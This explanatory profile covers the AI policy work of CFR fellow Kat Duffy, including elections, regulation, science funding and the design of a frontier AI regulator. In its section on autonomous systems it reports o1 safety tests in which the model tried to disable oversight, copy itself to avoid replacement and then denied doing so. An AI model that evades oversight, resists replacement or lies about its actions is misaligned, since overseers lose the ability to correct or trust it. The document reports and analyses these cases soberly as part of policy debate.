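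CFR's list leaves out the Packard Foundation, another member of Humanity AI, which made a separate twelve-month grant of $150,000 in 2026. The Packard Foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations* (2026) describes LEAD AI more narrowly than CFR does, as a forum on AI and security, specifically the ethics of using AI in war and surveillance. The two grants total $650,000. None of the supporters on record is an AI company, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But the Humanity AI foundations believe the public should have more say over AI, and LEAD AI's emphasis on democratic principles is close to that view.

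### What the program does

LEAD AI's Science Fair series introduces CFR's audience to new technologies that may affect foreign affairs. Its subjects so far have included quantum computing and nuclear fusion. For the fusion session, Duffy interviewed Kimberly Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Tammy Ma, who runs the laboratory's fusion institute, about American competitiveness and energy security. On 16 January 2026, she also took part in an event with Gorjan Alagic and Spyridon Michalakis on quantum computing and encryption, which was probably the series' quantum session.

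Duffy applied the program's premise in a piece for the general public in October 2026, when CFR's education staff published her answers to four questions from students about AI. CFR had collected the questions by asking teachers what their students wanted to know. Asked whether anything could be done about the dangers, Duffy replied that the federal government had not taken on governing AI, but that American states run much of what affects daily life, including schools and policing. She said state and local decisions would therefore shape what software pupils use in class, how health insurers use AI to decide on care, and whether local police use facial recognition. She encouraged students to start there, by organising or by helping elected officials understand the technology.

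Another question was about beating China. Duffy pointed out that nobody agrees on what the race is or where it ends, and suggested that students ask instead where the United States needs to lead, and why. Her own answer was that AI systems around the world should reflect due process, accountability and fairness. This is close to LEAD AI's first line of inquiry, but she didn't explain how a school or police force could check a system for those qualities. The piece works as civic education, but a local official would need more detail before buying software.

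There is little evidence yet that LEAD AI has changed anyone's decisions. According to CFR's annual report, a separate CFR task force on economic security briefed nearly thirty members of Congress, and several of its recommendations entered draft bills. The report lists LEAD AI's launch and its Science Fair series but no results of that kind, which is not surprising because the program was at most a year old when that fiscal year ended. The grants show that foundations have confidence in the program, but they are not evidence that it has influenced policy.

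### Other public roles

Outside CFR, Duffy has been a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Geopolitics, an expert group. The Forum's profile of her dates from about 2025, so she may have left since. According to CFR's biography, the Forum also named her an expert adviser to an earlier initiative on working with civil society as new technologies spread, and she has lectured on technology policy at Yale, Stanford and Georgetown. The Org lists her on the advisory board of Connect Humanity, a nonprofit that works to expand internet access.

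Her two CFR titles seem unchanged as of December 2026. CFR used both in its annual report and again in October, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists both on its contributor page. Her CFR biography mentions only the fellowship, probably because CFR wrote it before LEAD AI began.

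## What has she argued about AI, and with whom?

Duffy's arguments about AI have changed with the policy debate. In 2023 and 2024 she focused on elections, in 2025 on federal research money, and in 2026 on the oversight of AI companies and autonomous systems. She wrote several of the main pieces with other people, so her interviews and the section she signed in a joint article are the best guide to her own views.

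### Elections in 2024

By mid-February 2024, *Foreign Affairs* had published "Defending the Year of Democracy", which Duffy wrote with Katie Harbath. According to an article reposted by The Living Library, Harbath had spent a decade at Facebook from 2011, building its election integrity work from scratch. The two examined how AI, cybersecurity and internet governance would affect that year's more than eighty elections, according to CFR's *The President's Inbox Recap*.

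Duffy had explained her own concerns in late 2023 on the CFR podcast *The Year of AI and Elections*, with Yoel Roth, a fellow member of her task force. She called the situation "post-market, pre-norms" because companies were already selling powerful AI tools to the public, but there were few laws and no shared sense of when using them was acceptable. Like her task force, she expected AI to make fakes cheaper and easier to produce, and she thought an app might soon make them for about $1.99.

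Duffy worried more about general distrust than about any single fake. If everything can be fake, people may stop believing what is true, an effect known as the liar's dividend. For example, a candidate who is filmed taking a bribe can dismiss the real video as a forgery once voters know that software can produce one like it. She thought that false information had done the most harm in past elections by making people doubt the process. She also pointed out that some people would make fakes only for the advertising money, with no political aim.

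At the same time, she thought the defences were getting weaker. Platforms could not watch every country closely, and the outside researchers who might have alerted them were facing partisan attacks. In March 2024 she told Semafor, in *US braces for foreign interference in 2024 election*, that the threat from Russia would be "higher than it has ever been" but that its impact was unclear.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) argued in February that the leading technological threat was the spread of false, hateful and violent content on social media, not the creation of content with AI. Events mostly supported that view. In August, Microsoft's threat analysts found that nearly all the actors they followed wanted to use AI, but that many had gone back to simple edits, misleading descriptions and false logos (Atlantic Council, 2024). After most of the year's elections were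 over, Motyl and Gurley judged in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that many of the most influential pieces of media showed real events.

These findings are evidence against the fear that a flood of fakes would decide elections. They provide less evidence about the liar's dividend, which is hard to measure because when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake, there is no fake to count. Precautions may also have helped. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), 27 technology companies signed a one-year accord against deceptive AI election content, and Google restricted its chatbot's answers about elections. Looking back on the year, the Munich Security Conference warned against complacency because it expected AI to become more persuasive and more common.

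### Can the United States lead on regulation?

Duffy discussed this question with James Lindsay, CFR's director of studies, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*, a podcast that CFR released on 13 February 2024. She answered with a qualified yes. China regulated its AI systems strongly and the European Union was preparing a broad law, but the United States had not even passed a federal data privacy law. In practice, American companies were governing AI through their own rules. Duffy objected that corporate governance exists "to manage investor risk" and may even work against the interests of society.

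She wanted government to step in where the market was almost certain to fail, such as in AI for less widely used languages, a gap her task force had also noted. She also argued that guardrails don't necessarily hold back innovation, because limits can encourage creativity, focus investment and reduce waste. She gave no example of a rule that had done so, and she acknowledged that many people saw Europe's requirements as a barrier.

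The National Taxpayers Union's *Letter to the White House* made the opposing case, warning the Biden administration that a premature, comprehensive AI law could hamper innovation in the long term. It asked for flexible principles instead. Duffy's position was closer to this than it may seem, because she didn't want the United States to rely on regulation alone. She also wanted it to help connect the roughly 30 percent of the world still offline, and to give engineers from poorer countries better access to the bodies that set technical standards. She said China had gained ground in Africa by supplying affordable networks.

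She was also watching two Supreme Court disputes, one of them over the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Duffy warned that without the doctrine, questions about any future AI law would go to judges, who would be slow and might disagree with each other.

The other, *Murthy v. Missouri*, concerned whether officials had unlawfully pressured social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Duffy drew on her time helping to lead an organization she did not name, evidently GNI. She said companies that had seen foreign governments raid their offices and arrest their staff knew what coercion was, and knew they could refuse an American official. She was more worried that US agencies had stopped talking to the platforms, even though the Supreme Court had suspended the lower court's order restricting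 such contact.

In June 2024 the Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, as she had feared. It dismissed *Murthy* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not settle when persuasion becomes coercion.

### Public science and AI leadership

Duffy made her next major argument, about research funding, with Sebastian Elbaum, then CFR's technologist in residence. *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI* (Duffy and Elbaum, 2025), published on 30 May 2025, criticised plans to protect federal AI research while cutting the wider work of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science.

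They gave three main reasons. First, AI depends on other parts of computing that public money also supports, such as databases, networks, cybersecurity and programming languages. Second, AI is most useful when experts in chemistry, biology or engineering apply it to their own problems, so cutting those fields would be like buying a supercomputer and having nothing worthwhile to run on it. Third, nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from. Neural networks transformed AI after university researchers had worked on them for decades, while many people dismissed the idea.

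Duffy and Elbaum defended public spending even though private companies now pay for most leading AI systems, as Duffy had told Lindsay. They argued that companies look for near-term returns and neglect basic research. As an example of good public spending, they cited a national supercomputing center that gives thousands of researchers at 200 universities access to computing for $10 million a year. They compared this with the estimated $170 million that Meta spent on training one model. The comparison shows how cheap the access is, but not that the center produces comparable results.

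The administration defended its changes in general terms. In a statement that Event Frontier reproduced, the NSF said it still prioritised "cutting-edge discovery science" and had ended awards that did not match its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation.

The cuts were already under way when the article appeared. By 21 May 2025, new NSF grants were 51 percent below their ten-year average and the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 existing grants, according to The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*. By July the agency had lost a third of its staff, the president of its staff union said in the American Institute of Physics' *The Week of July 28, 2025* (2025).

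Duffy and Elbaum blamed the House's "Big, Beautiful Bill", but Congress sets the NSF's yearly budget in separate appropriations bills. The administration sought to cut that budget by more than 50 percent, while a House bill proposed a cut of about 20 percent, according to the American Institute of Physics. Even approved money was at risk from impoundment, in which a president withholds funds that Congress has granted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) described a fight over the practice.

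In late April 2026 the administration removed every member of the NSF's board. By then grantmaking had "slowed to a crawl", according to the Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (2026). So Duffy and Elbaum were right to see a serious threat to public science. Their larger claim, that the United States would lose ground in AI as a result, will take longer to test, because the research they had in mind can take decades to produce useful results.

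### Autonomous systems and human control

Duffy made her clearest statement about AI that resists its overseers in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which CFR published on 12 January 2026. Six fellows, including McGuire and Duffy, each signed a separate section. In hers, "Two Tracks, No Map", Duffy predicted that policymakers would swing between enforcing new rules and arguing about what autonomous systems mean for law and rights.

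On enforcement, she pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and to new rules in China, Illinois, Colorado and California. She thought putting such laws into practice would be much harder than drafting them.

On the more theoretical side, she expected AI developers to draw attention to "superintelligence" and to "model welfare", the idea that AI systems might become conscious and deserve moral consideration. She argued that these debates had a practical basis, and gave two examples:

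- In safety tests, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight mechanism and to copy itself to avoid replacement. When researchers confronted it, it denied its actions 99 percent of the time.
- In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which AI agents had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by themselves.

"The edge cases of 2025 won't remain edge cases for long," she wrote. But only the o1 tests involved a model acting against the people in charge of it, since the agents in the cyberattack were serving their human operators. The 99 percent figure measures how often o1 denied what it had done, not how often it tried to escape. Duffy did not describe the test conditions, which a reader would need to judge the danger. She also did not predict that humans will lose control of AI or say how likely that is.

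Her main concern was who should be responsible for what AI agents do. Suppose an agent signs a contract its owner never wanted. The law could hold the owner or the developer responsible, or it could treat the agent as a "legal actor" with duties of its own. It could also make the agent a "legal person" with rights, as American law does with corporations. Duffy did not choose between these options. She warned that countries with permissive rules might attract investment in AI agents, much as offshore financial centers attract capital. She also warned that China's system might prove better suited to deploying agents than Europe's. This is plausible, but she offered no evidence that companies were already choosing countries on that basis.

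Her colleagues disagreed about how fast AI was advancing. Chris McGuire, who specialises in China and emerging technologies, thought an "AI takeoff" might be starting, with capabilities improving fast enough to transform the economy and national security. Michael Horowitz, senior fellow for technology and innovation, thought superintelligence unlikely and expected wider adoption to matter more. Adam Segal urged humility about what outsiders know of China's progress. Jessica Brandt, who works on technology and national security, argued there was no single AI race. Duffy later made a similar point to students.

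Duffy's emphasis had shifted since 2023. When Roth complained on the podcast that fears of a superintelligent AI conquering humanity were distracting people from the coming elections, Duffy said she "could not agree more" about the need to focus on immediate risks, though she did not dismiss the long-term danger. Her 2026 section treated AI that evades oversight as a problem policymakers would soon face.

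### A regulator for frontier AI

Six months later Duffy addressed who should test the most advanced models, in response to a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the brokerage firms that fund it and is supervised by a federal agency. AI companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Bloomberg soon reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

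Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) responded in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which CFR's list of publications dates to 23 July. Vinh Nguyen, CFR's senior fellow for AI, joined the National Security Agency's Stokes Program at seventeen and became the agency's first chief responsible AI officer, according to CFR's *Vinh Nguyen*. Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, and now directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Their experience probably shaped the passages on secrecy and measurement, but all three signed the whole article.

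They thought a body modelled on FINRA could work if its designers first solved several problems, the most basic being independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust in the ratings. To avoid a similar conflict, Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs and fund them differently. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, for example by pairing RAND's national security expertise with the Center for Democracy & Technology's civil rights expertise.

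Evaluators also need access to models, but companies now decide who gets it, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The article proposes tying several years of company funding to guaranteed access, including to models a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. If testers learned that a model could break into a power grid, the public might see only a poor safety rating. The company would receive a confidential account of the problem, and officials with security clearances would see the technical details. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to settle who would see what before the first such finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. Intelligence agencies could help testers understand current threats but would not write the tests.

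The science of testing was another weakness, because models change after a test and benchmarks stop being informative once most models score highly. The three therefore preferred to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and to describe early results as provisional. They also proposed scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protected funding for work in areas such as privacy.

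Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, which was not written as a reply, argues for starting with legislation. It calls relying solely on industry self-regulation a mixture of naivety and hubris. Nguyen and colleagues share that distrust, but they would begin designing the body without waiting for a law. An agreement that ties funding to access binds only the companies that sign it, and barring the others from the American market would probably require legal authority. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain where that authority would come from, or who would provide the non-industry money for the standards.

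In 2024, Duffy told Lindsay that corporate governance was the wrong tool for protecting society. Two years later, she was willing to let AI companies pay for part of their own oversight, as long as they had no influence over the standards.
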